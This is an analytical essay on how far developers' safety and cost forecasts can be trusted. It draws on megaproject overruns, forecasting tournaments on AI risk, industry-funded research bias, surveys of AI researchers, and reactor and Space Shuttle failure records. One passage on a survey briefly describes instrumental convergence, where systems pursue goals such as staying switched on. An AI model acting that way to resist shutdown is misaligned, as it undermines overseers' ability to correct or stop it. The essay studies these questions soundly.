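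Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, has collected the most relevant records. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), which he wrote with Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl, compares the estimated and final costs of 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels in 20 countries. Nearly nine in ten cost more than their promoters had forecast. The average overrun was 28%, or 45% for railways, and estimates had not improved in seventy years.

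Forecasts of schedules are no better. Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report in *How Big Things Get Done* (2023) that, of more than 16,000 projects of many kinds, only 8.5% met both their budget and their deadline. The average cost overrun was 120% for nuclear power plants and 1% for solar farms. Solar farm builders install the same panel thousands of times, so they soon learn what the work costs, while nuclear plant builders may do each difficult job only once.

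Flyvbjerg distinguishes two reasons for low cost estimates. One is honest optimism, in which planners imagine the work going smoothly and forget how similar projects went. The other is what he calls strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters deliberately understate the cost because a truthful figure might lose them the contract or the public money. The 2002 paper concluded that deliberate understatement was the better explanation, since honest forecasters should sometimes overestimate and should have improved over seventy years.

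Cost records alone cannot distinguish lying from sincere bias, because both produce estimates that are too low. Honest people can share a bias, and they may not learn from their errors if they have retired or moved on before the final cost is known. In the experiments with bargainers and valuers, people made errors that favoured their own side even when they were rewarded for accuracy.

Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau pointed out in 2013 that overruns can appear without any bias at all. Suppose a city is choosing among five railway routes that would each really cost $1 billion. Honest engineers estimate each cost with independent errors that have a standard deviation of $200 million, and the city builds the route with the lowest estimate. That estimate will average about $770 million, and a project budgeted at that figure will overrun by 30%. (The same arithmetic makes the most optimistic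 of five honest developers the likeliest to go ahead with a dangerous step.)

Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui challenged the data more directly in 2018. They argued that Flyvbjerg measures overruns from early estimates, before anyone has settled what the project will include, so later additions look like errors. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues replied that the estimate to judge is the one decision-makers had when they approved the project. If a government agrees to a railway because it is told the cost will be $1 billion, it has received bad information even if everyone expected the plans to grow. That seems the right test for a safety claim too, because a customer or regulator has to act on the claim when the developer makes it.

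Flyvbjerg's remedy works whichever explanation is right. An outsider collects similar finished projects, sees how far their costs exceeded the estimates, and adjusts the new estimate to match. In 2004 guidance based on his data, the British government told planners to add 57% to a railway's estimated cost for an 80% chance of staying within budget. Safety work also has a cost and a deadline, so a reader can check a company's promise to finish its safeguards before launch against the record of similar projects. Enough similar projects are hard to find when the technology is new.

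### AI specialists and skilled generalists

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) directly compared specialists with generalists. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions, mostly about world politics. Many superforecasters earned that name in a contest that the American intelligence agencies' research arm ran from 2011 to 2015. The contest's questions generally looked between a month and a year ahead, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

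From June to October 2022, the participants forecast dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI, and tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side moved the other much in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. (Surveys have also asked much larger groups of AI researchers about their worries.)

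The experts were not a random sample. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, which has long taken these risks seriously. The superforecasters' good record on questions due within a year may be weak evidence of how well they can forecast as far ahead as 2100.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports results for the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate overall. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend.

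The groups tied overall, but some forecasts were far off. The table's first four rows give the probability each group assigned to something that happened, and the last two compare median forecasts with the actual figures. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts in the field | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
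| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | AI reached it |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | AI reached it |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | AI reached it |
| AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | AI reached gold level in July 2025 |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

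In all six rows, the people closest to a technology were more optimistic about it than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate only where progress was fast. The AI experts were less surprised than the superforecasters by how fast AI improved, but the climate experts, who also expected more progress than the superforecasters did, were further from the truth. Six questions are too few to show whether the AI experts understood their field better or were as optimistic as the other experts and luckier.

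Even the AI experts underestimated progress. Averaged over the four AI questions, they assigned a probability of 24.6% to the actual outcomes, while the superforecasters assigned 9.7%. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert on a newer panel is also substantially underestimating progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their views about catastrophe, so the track records do not yet favour either side of the argument about long-term risk. In a smaller follow-up, FRI brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The worried group, all domain experts, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.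 At least one group is badly wrong, although both contain able people who heard the other side's arguments.

### Forecasting that a thing will work, and that it will be safe

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within days of reading about the speech, and the first reactor ran nine years later. This story proves very little about the limits of expertise, because people remember Rutherford's remark for being wrong, and hardly anyone repeats the correct dismissals of perpetual motion machines. Open Philanthropy notes that writers who doubt long-range forecasting list failures like this one, while those who believe in it list successes.

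Rutherford was wrong about whether a technology would work. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb knew that it would work but underestimated its power, and the fallout was deadly. An engineer can therefore be right about a product's success and wrong about its safety. A company that underestimates what its next AI system can do may prepare safeguards for a weaker one. If it is also too optimistic about its schedule, like the promoters Flyvbjerg studied, it will expect those safeguards to be ready sooner than they are.

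Nearly all the scored technology forecasts are about whether and when something will arrive. The nuclear forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues scored come closest to testing judgement about danger. The specialists did well on them, but they were predicting what governments would decide rather than how machines would fail.

Forecasts of rare accidents are also very hard to score. Suppose a plant has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year. One engineer correctly says 1% every year, and another says the risk is zero. Their expected Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.0099 and 0.0100, even though the second engineer has dismissed a real danger to people living nearby. FRI's "no change" rule did well partly for this reason, since many of the unlikely events in its tournament did not happen.

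A harsher scoring rule would penalize the second engineer heavily, but only after the accident. Before then, a forecaster's record can show whether they can tell a 20% chance from a 70% chance, which is useful when a developer predicts that a prototype will pass its tests. It shows almost nothing about whether they can tell one in a thousand from one in a million. Participants in the 25-year forecasts could not express such differences because they had to round their answers to the nearest 10%, so a forecaster who saw a 4% chance of disaster and one who saw a one-in-a-billion chance both had to write 0.

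## Experts with and without a stake compared

Forecasts of rare accidents are hard to score, but researchers can compare experts with and without a stake in a question without waiting for an accident. Some have sorted published studies by who paid for them, and others have sorted experts' survey answers by employer. The people compared are professionals doing their real jobs, unlike the participants in most of the experiments on bias. But nobody assigned them to their employers at random, so a gap between the groups can have several causes.

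### Published studies sorted by funder

Medicine has the most data, because companies pay for many trials of their own products and most published reports name the funder. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues updated *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. The review covers 75 papers that compare company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funders. It draws on more than 8,000 trials, according to Sismondo's *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021).

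Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50% of the other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67% of the company-funded ones would.

Poor technique does not seem to explain the gap. The Cochrane review found no difference in how well the studies randomised patients, followed them up, or reported the outcomes they had planned to report. Company-funded studies were better at blinding, or keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. A reader checking for the standard flaws would therefore not notice anything wrong.

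The review is much less informative about harm, which matters more for a developer's safety claims. Only four papers compared findings on side effects. Company-funded studies were 1.37 times as likely to report favourable findings, but the confidence interval runs from 0.64 to 2.93, which is compatible with a large bias in the sponsor's favour, no bias, or a bias against the sponsor. The reviewers rated this evidence as very low in quality.

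Some smaller comparisons have found much wider gaps. Friedberg and colleagues (1999) collected studies of whether six new cancer drugs were worth their cost. Only 5% of the company-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of the nonprofit-funded ones. This is the comparison of drug studies that Goldman cited. It covered just 44 studies, and the same researchers later moderated their conclusions about costs.

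Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) examined 106 reviews of the health effects of passive smoking. Of the reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that it was harmless, compared with 13% of the others, so that conclusion was about seven times as likely. After adjusting for the quality of the reviews and other factors, Barnes and Bero found that the odds of it were 88 times as high for authors with industry ties. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* treated this ratio of odds as a ratio of probabilities, reporting that these authors were 88 times more likely to reach that conclusion. Three-quarters of the articles did not disclose who had funded them.

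The widest gap is over bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics that can act like the hormone oestrogen. Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes (2005) counted the animal studies of low doses and found that none of the 11 funded by industry reported a significant effect, while 94 of the 104 funded by governments did.

| Research | Conclusion that suited the industry | Studies with industry money or ties | Other studies |
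|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of cancer drugs | Not unfavourable | 19 of 20 (95%) | 15 of 24 (63%) |
| Reviews of passive smoking | Not harmful | 29 of 31 (94%) | 10 of 75 (13%) |
| Low doses of bisphenol A | No significant effect | 11 of 11 (100%) | 10 of 104 (10%) |

A gap this wide shows that some of the researchers are wrong, but it doesn't show which ones. On passive smoking, later evidence of harm contradicted the industry's position. The dispute over bisphenol A is less settled. Vom Saal had spent years arguing that low doses do harm, and even public bodies with no product to sell have disagreed about which experiments to believe. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded from its own large study that existing uses were safe, while several university teams that had worked with animals from the same study reported effects at low doses. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority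 cut the daily intake it considers tolerable by a factor of 20,000. Germany's risk assessment institute considered a limit a thousand times higher than that sufficient.

### How a sponsor can get a favourable result

A company can get the answer it wants without inventing any data. Sismondo argues that the term "sponsorship" is misleading, because drug companies and their contractors usually design, run, analyse and write up the trials. These contractors receive 70–75% of the industry's spending on clinical trials. Developers that test their own machines or software have at least as much control.

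The company's first chance to skew the results comes when it chooses what to compare the product with. If it tests a new drug against a rival's, for example, too small a dose of the rival drug will make the new one look more effective, and too large a dose will make the new one seem to have fewer side effects. The company can do either and still describe the trial accurately in its report.

The choice of outcome matters in the same way. Researchers often record a surrogate, a measurement that stands in for what patients care about, such as cholesterol level instead of heart attacks. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* covers 192 trials of statins, which lower cholesterol, and 189 of them reported only surrogates. A surrogate is quicker and cheaper to measure, but a drug can improve it and still harm people in some other way. Short trials also miss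 harms that develop slowly. Sismondo cites Merck as a company that used most of these techniques in its trials of the painkiller rofecoxib. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

In the bisphenol A studies, the choice of animal may have mattered most. Vom Saal and Hughes pointed out that many studies that found no effect used a strain of rat that responds weakly to oestrogen. AECL's day of tests at Tyler was also poorly suited to revealing a problem, although probably nobody intended that.

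A company can also leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) measured this for antidepressants, because companies had to register their trials with the FDA, which kept its own assessments of the results. The FDA judged 38 of 74 trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive, and three appeared as negative. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA had judged only 51% positive. Both the FDA's reviewers and the journals' readers relied on trials run by companies with a stake in the results, but the reviewers had access to all 74.

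Finally, the sponsor can interpret the numbers generously. Cochrane found that results and conclusions agreed less often in company-funded studies (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers). *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* found that 40% of industry-supported meta-analyses, which pool earlier trials, recommended the new drug without reservation, compared with 22% of the rest. This difference could be due to chance, but an earlier comparison by the same researchers, which closely matched papers by drug and disease, found a statistically significant one. So a reader should give a developer's measurements more weight than its summary of them, and ask for the measurements when there is only a summary.

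Outsiders can seldom check the underlying measurements. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. The full trial plan was available for 359, but only five had data that others could use directly. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. These percentages are probably higher than for ordinary trials, since successful trials attract more citations.

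### Whether companies simply back winners

Much of the link between industry funding and favorable results could have an innocent explanation. A company screens many compounds and drops most of them before paying for a large trial, so the drugs it tests may be better than average. Sismondo overlooks this possibility when he writes that one can "only conclude" that industry funding biases the outcomes.

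An invented example shows that Cochrane's ratio of 1.34 fits both a very trustworthy company and one whose trials are nearly worthless. Suppose half of all new drugs work, and independent trials reach a favourable conclusion about 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. Half of the independent trials will then be favourable, and Cochrane's ratio implies that 67% of company-funded trials will be. If companies run equally fair trials but choose their drugs well, about 78% of the drugs they test must work, and a drug with a favourable company trial has a 94% chance of working. If companies choose no better than anyone else, their trials must be favourable for 54% of the drugs that don't work, and a drug with a favourable company trial has only a 60% chance of working.

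Trials between rival products can help separate the two explanations. *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*, a summary of an earlier edition of the Cochrane review, reports that conclusions were 5.9 times as likely to favour the drug under test when its maker had paid as when the maker of the comparison drug had. Stephan Heres and colleagues (2006) found that, among the trials they reviewed comparing newer antipsychotic drugs with each other, 90% of the company-funded ones favoured the sponsor's drug. Olanzapine beat risperidone, risperidone beat quetiapine, and quetiapine beat olanzapine. Companies may have funded only the trials they expected to win, but trials of the same two drugs also reached opposite conclusions depending on who had paid. Selective funding cannot easily explain that, since two drugs can't each be better than the other for the same patients and purpose.

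Another test compares trials of the same treatment. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined eight studies that did this, covering 2,725 trials. Lundh, who led the Cochrane review, was also on this team. The results were expressed as a ratio, where 1 means no difference and a lower number means that commercially funded trials showed bigger benefits. The overall ratio was 0.95, with a confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.06, so funding had no clear effect.

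Nejstgaard and colleagues got a different result when they separated two kinds of study. The ratio was 1.06 in studies that assessed only whether a trial had commercial funding, and 0.88 in studies that assessed whether the funder was likely to have influenced the trial. The second ratio means that trials at high risk of such influence exaggerated the benefits by about 12% on average. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, but they want others to confirm it because it conflicts with earlier work.

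These results support the innocent explanation up to a point. When researchers compare like with like, much of the sponsorship effect seems to disappear. But such comparisons also exclude some of the ways a sponsor can bias results. Comparing trials of the same treatment against the same alternative can't show whether a company chose a weak alternative, and unpublished trials are usually missing. Huseyin Naci and colleagues (2014) similarly found that company-funded statin trials reported about the same fall in cholesterol as other trials after adjusting for the statin and dose. The companies' measurements were apparently sound, and the differences before adjustment came from the drugs and doses they had compared.

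In at least one case the effect was reversed. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled 49 animal studies of whether statins protect arteries, and those without industry money found larger benefits. Even so, 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies drew favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 others, although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The industry-sponsored studies may have found smaller benefits because companies want to know whether a drug works before paying for human trials, while university researchers may gain more from a striking result. If so, the tests a developer runs for its own decisions deserve more trust than those it runs to persuade a buyer, even when the same engineers carry out both.

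### Experts sorted by employer

A study's design can produce a favourable result even if everyone involved has sound opinions, whereas surveys of experts examine those opinions directly. In 1992 Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic published a survey of toxicologists and the public about the dangers of chemicals. Toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. Toxicologists disagreed among themselves about whether animal studies can predict harm to people. An industry toxicologist who discounts animal studies will be reassured about most chemicals, and she may have good reasons for discounting them.

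Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith (1993) surveyed 1,011 American scientists and engineers about nuclear power and nuclear waste. Those in universities and in state and local government saw greater risks than those who worked as business consultants, in private research laboratories or for the federal government. The difference held regardless of field. The federal government had no profits to protect, but it was responsible for disposing of the country's nuclear waste, so it still had a reason to want the problem to look manageable.

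The survey also found that life scientists saw greater risks from nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who had not consented. The physicists probably knew more about how a waste container could leak, and the biologists more about how a leak would affect the body. But neither kind of knowledge determines how much consent should count, so the scientists' answers partly reflected their values. A company that consults only its own engineers will hear from people who differ from biologists in knowledge and values.

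Gene Rowe and George Wright (2001) doubted how much surveys like these could show. They reviewed nine studies that compared experts with the public and found little evidence that experts judged risks differently or more accurately. In the newer studies, the experts and the public differed in social and demographic characteristics known to affect how people see risk. Men tend to report lower risks than women, for instance, so a mostly male group of engineers could give low ratings that seem to reflect expertise but would have been much the same without it.

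Their criticism also applies to comparisons between employers. If a chemical company employs more men than a university does, or more people who distrust regulation, the two groups could answer differently even if neither job had changed anyone's mind. Researchers can adjust for such characteristics if they have measured them. Most surveys still can't show which group is more accurate, because they ask for ratings such as "high risk" that no later event could prove wrong.

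### AI researchers in companies and universities

The largest recent survey of AI researchers found only small differences between those with different employers. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) ran it from University College London in June and July 2024 and report the results in *What are AI researchers worried about?* They emailed 99,516 people chosen at random from the 165,226 who had written papers posted since 2020 in four AI-related sections of a public archive. The reported response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey. Only 5.3% finished it, and the analysis covers 4,260 people. About 77% of these worked in universities or research organisations, and the rest in industry or government.

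Researchers in companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name hype (7% against 4%) or job losses (9% against 7%) as their greatest worry. Almost none named the environment, compared with 2% of university researchers. Among university researchers, 47% said companies should need explicit permission to train AI on people's text and images, as did 43% of industry researchers, but the difference was not significant. The two groups were also about equally likely to think computer scientists are the best people to understand AI's risks. Only 3% of respondents named human extinction or a similar disaster as their greatest worry, and the figure was about the same in universities and industry, according to Karanam in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

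On this evidence, a stake in an AI company makes little difference to what researchers believe. But the survey may not have reached the people whose opinions matter most. It invited only published researchers, and companies keep much of their work on the most advanced systems secret. The industry group probably includes many people at firms that use AI rather than develop it. The survey also dates from mid-2024, which is old for this field.

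University researchers are not disinterested either, because their grants, reputations and job prospects also depend on AI. AI researchers' views differ much more from the public's than company researchers' views differ from university researchers'. Only 9% of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% in an official survey of the British public. The difference may be due to the researchers' knowledge, their enthusiasm, or an interest shared by the whole field. Comparing company and university researchers would not reveal the effect of a shared interest.

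The 3% figure is also easy to misread, because someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe may still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI researchers were asked for probabilities instead, and roughly 40% of them put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise that survey for treating researchers as forecasters. Their objection has some force, since experts have forecast other matters poorly, but a question about people's single greatest worry doesn't measure how likely they think a catastrophe is.

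O'Donovan and colleagues interpret their results as supporting the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea that the people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than those one step removed. If true, this suggests asking a developer's engineers rather than its sales staff. But their survey is weak evidence for the idea. Researchers reported a wide range of worries, but people can disagree and still be confident in their opinions. On the question about training data, 5% of researchers answered "don't know", compared with 25% of the public.

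Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked whether disagreement among AI experts comes from what they have read. He emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Most had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The others included PhD students and some of his LinkedIn contacts. Most of the AI safety researchers had taken part in the fellowship that funded the survey.

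The 111 respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. Three of the results show how the groups differed.

| Statement | Safety researchers | University researchers | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

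People in industry agreed most that others overstate the risks but least that safety work wastes time. Both results are weak evidence, because the averages imply that only about 14 industry respondents and seven safety researchers answered, so one or two people could have changed the order. The clearest difference is between the safety researchers and everyone else, but safety researchers also have a stake, since their jobs depend on others taking the danger seriously.

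Field also asked how well people knew some ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. 21% knew it fairly well or well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to think the risks were overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

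The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Field ran a small test of whether reading changes opinions. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology and the fourth a news article that did not mention such dangers. Opinions hardly changed, and the differences between passages were not significant. Fewer than 90 people continued past the reading, so he could have missed a moderate effect, and years of study might change opinions more than a short passage does. But the result does not support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if somebody explained the arguments.

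### Whether the job shapes the view

Working for a developer could change what people believe, or people could choose jobs that suit what they already believe. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 newly qualified engineers, half think a technology is dangerous. If 20% of the worried engineers and 60% of the others go to work for its developers, the developers will employ 400 engineers, of whom 100 (25%) are worried. Among the 600 who work elsewhere, 400 (67%) are worried, even though no one has changed their mind.

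Now suppose that 400 of the engineers join the developers at random. At first 200 of them are worried, but after a few years of company meetings half of those have stopped worrying. A survey of the developers' staff would again find 25% worried, and a researcher with only that figure could not tell which story was true.

Comparing new employees with veterans only partly solves the problem. If the veterans are less worried, the job may have reassured them, or the more worried ones may have left. Some AI company employees have resigned and then warned the public, and a later survey would count them as outsiders. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to question the same people before, during and after their employment, which none of these surveys did.

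Working for a developer probably changes people's views of its product's safety, and people who already think it safe are probably more likely to take the job. Law students randomly assigned to a side began to favour it within an hour, so a job that lasts years very likely changes some opinions. People who think a technology might kill them are also likely to be less keen to build it. If the job has changed an engineer's opinion, the one she held on the day she joined might be a better guide, although she knew less then. If engineers chose the job because it suited their views, each may be judging as honestly as any outsider, but their agreement is weak evidence of safety, because the company would have hired mostly unworried people whether or not its product was safe.

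Even without bias, experts' views can differ by employer because people inside a company learn things that outsiders don't. Industry toxicologists may see chemicals as benign because they have read unpublished tests that came out well. Employees may also be more worried than outsiders if they know about accidents that the company has kept quiet. Finding out which group is right requires comparing what the experts claimed with how often the product failed, not just sorting them by employer.

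## Claimed failure rates and what happened

Checking a developer's safety claim against experience requires a failure rate written down in advance and a product that has run long enough to test it. Nuclear reactors, the Space Shuttle, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine and Waymo's driverless cars all have records that allow at least a rough comparison. The failure rates claimed by NASA's managers and by AECL, the Therac-25's manufacturer, were far too low. The reactor analysts were wrong by much less, if at all, and Waymo's figures have so far held up when outsiders checked them.

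### How analysts estimate a reactor's risk

Analysts use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often a system will fail, based on the failure rates of its parts and the ways those failures can combine. For a reactor, they start with an event that could lead to an accident, such as a broken cooling pipe, and work out the chance that every safeguard against it fails.

In a simplified plant, a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, and either of two emergency pumps can then keep the fuel covered with water. Each pump fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the pumps fail independently, the expected rate of core damage is

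1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million reactor-years.

This result is too low if the pumps can fail from a common cause, as with an aircraft's hydraulic pumps. If a closed valve that stops both pumps causes one in ten of each pump's failures, the chance of losing both rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0011 (0.1 × 0.01, plus 0.009 × 0.009), and core damage becomes about eleven times as frequent. Analysts repeat the calculation for every starting event they can think of and add up the results.

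*Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) argues that a common shortcut makes estimates of core damage frequency too low. Analysts often assume that the share of starting events that end in core damage equals the long-run chance that the safeguards are out of order. But a pump that is working when a pipe breaks, for example, may still fail during the days of pumping that follow.

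### The Reactor Safety Study and the accidents that followed

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had not calculated the probability of a major reactor accident. A study for Congress had found that an accident could kill 3,400 people if the emergency cooling and the containment building both failed. The AEC polled experts and called the probability "exceedingly low", about one in a million per reactor-year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The AEC admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

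The AEC later asked Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a full calculation. Congress broke up the AEC before he finished, and the new NRC published the result, also known as WASH-1400. The NRC describes it as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment. In the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), Rasmussen's team examined two American plants in detail and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. The agency that commissioned the work had spent years promoting reactors, yet this was fifty times the rate it had suggested in 1957. (The comparison is loose, because the 1957 accident also required the containment to fail.)

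The physicist Harold Lewis chaired a review of the study for the NRC. His group included a former head of the AEC's safety research and an academic critic of the industry. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues wrote in their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978) that they could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but thought Rasmussen's team had "greatly understated" the uncertainty. In response, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in a January 1979 policy statement.

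Ten weeks later, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. Workers had left valves closed on the backup water lines, so the backup pumps started but delivered no water for the first eight minutes. That mistake probably did not decide the outcome. A relief valve had also stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The containment building held, and very little radiation escaped. Supporters of the Reactor Safety Study point out that it had identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as important dangers.

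Chernobyl followed in 1986. In 2011, a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators at the Fukushima plant at once, and three cores melted. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts Fukushima as either one accident or three. By then, the world's reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, perhaps 11,000 of them in light-water reactors, the type Rasmussen's team studied.

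| What counts | Accidents | Observed rate per reactor-year | Multiple of the 1975 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reactors, Fukushima counted once | 3 | 1 in 4,800 | 4 |
| All reactors, Fukushima counted three times | 5 | 1 in 2,900 | 7 |
| Light-water reactors, Fukushima counted once | 2 | 1 in 5,500 | 4 |
| Light-water reactors, Fukushima counted three times | 4 | 1 in 2,750 | 7 |

Counting partial melts in early and experimental reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, would raise the rate further.

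The industry had defended the 1975 estimate. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in the journal *Nuclear Technology*, argued from the experience of commercial and US Navy reactors that the core-melt figure could not be too low. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* drew on work by the Electric Power Research Institute, which American electricity companies fund. It concluded that the true rate was less than four times the estimate, and probably below it. The actual rate has been roughly within that limit if Fukushima counts as one core melt, but clearly above it if Fukushima counts as three.

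Defenders object that pooled counts mix old designs with new ones. Chernobyl's reactor, for instance, had no Western-style containment building, and its power could surge when its cooling water boiled. Two of the three accidents also happened in the first 4,000 or so reactor-years, and only one in the roughly 16,000 since. If the risk had never changed, the chance of at least two of the three happening that early would be about 10%, so the record suggests that reactors became safer but does not prove it.

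American plants alone have had one core-damage accident in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At the study's rate, the chance of at least one would be about 22%, so the record is consistent with the Rasmussen team's estimate. But it is equally consistent with a rate of one in 1,500 reactor-years.

The physicist Suvrat Raju argued in 2016 that the number of accidents worldwide is enough to rule out the industry's calculated accident frequencies with high confidence, even allowing for reasonable differences in safety between regions and periods. A simple calculation supports him on the lowest figures. If every reactor had a core-damage rate of one in a million per reactor-year, the chance of three or more accidents in 14,500 reactor-years would be about one in two million. The case against a rate of one in 20,000 is much weaker. At that rate, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 4%,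 and the chance of two or more in light-water reactors alone would be about 11%.

New reactor designs have not run long enough for their operating records to test claims about their safety. Some developers claim accident rates below one in a million per reactor-year, and by the rule of three it would take three million reactor-years without an accident to confirm that. Studying smaller mishaps could help, and *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* does this with a database of 99 nuclear events. But an analyst then has to assume that minor accidents and meltdowns follow the same statistical pattern.

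### Two estimates inside NASA

NASA's managers made larger errors than the reactor analysts. After the loss of *Challenger* in January 1986, Feynman wrote *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident. He found that managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, he pointed out, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

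The Shuttle flew 135 times, and NASA lost *Challenger* on the 25th flight and *Columbia* in 2003. The chance of at least two losses in 135 flights was about 39% if the engineers' figure was right, and just under one in a million if the managers' figure was right.

The managers do not seem to have calculated their number from experience. Louis Ullian, the official responsible for range safety, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of earlier rockets, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs, and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials had objected in a 1985 document that these rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

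For the main engines, he collected estimates from several groups.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of engine failure per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Feynman also made his own rough estimate. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 of those failures in the first half of that time. He guessed that at least one new kind of fault would appear in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess implies at least one new kind of fault per 500 engine-missions, not counting any known faults that NASA had not fixed.

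The maker's engineers were much more optimistic than the engineers at Marshall, so technical training did not guarantee a cautious estimate. Feynman gathered some of these opinions informally after the accident, when hindsight may have made people more pessimistic. This is less of a problem for Ullian's count, because it came from rockets that had already flown.

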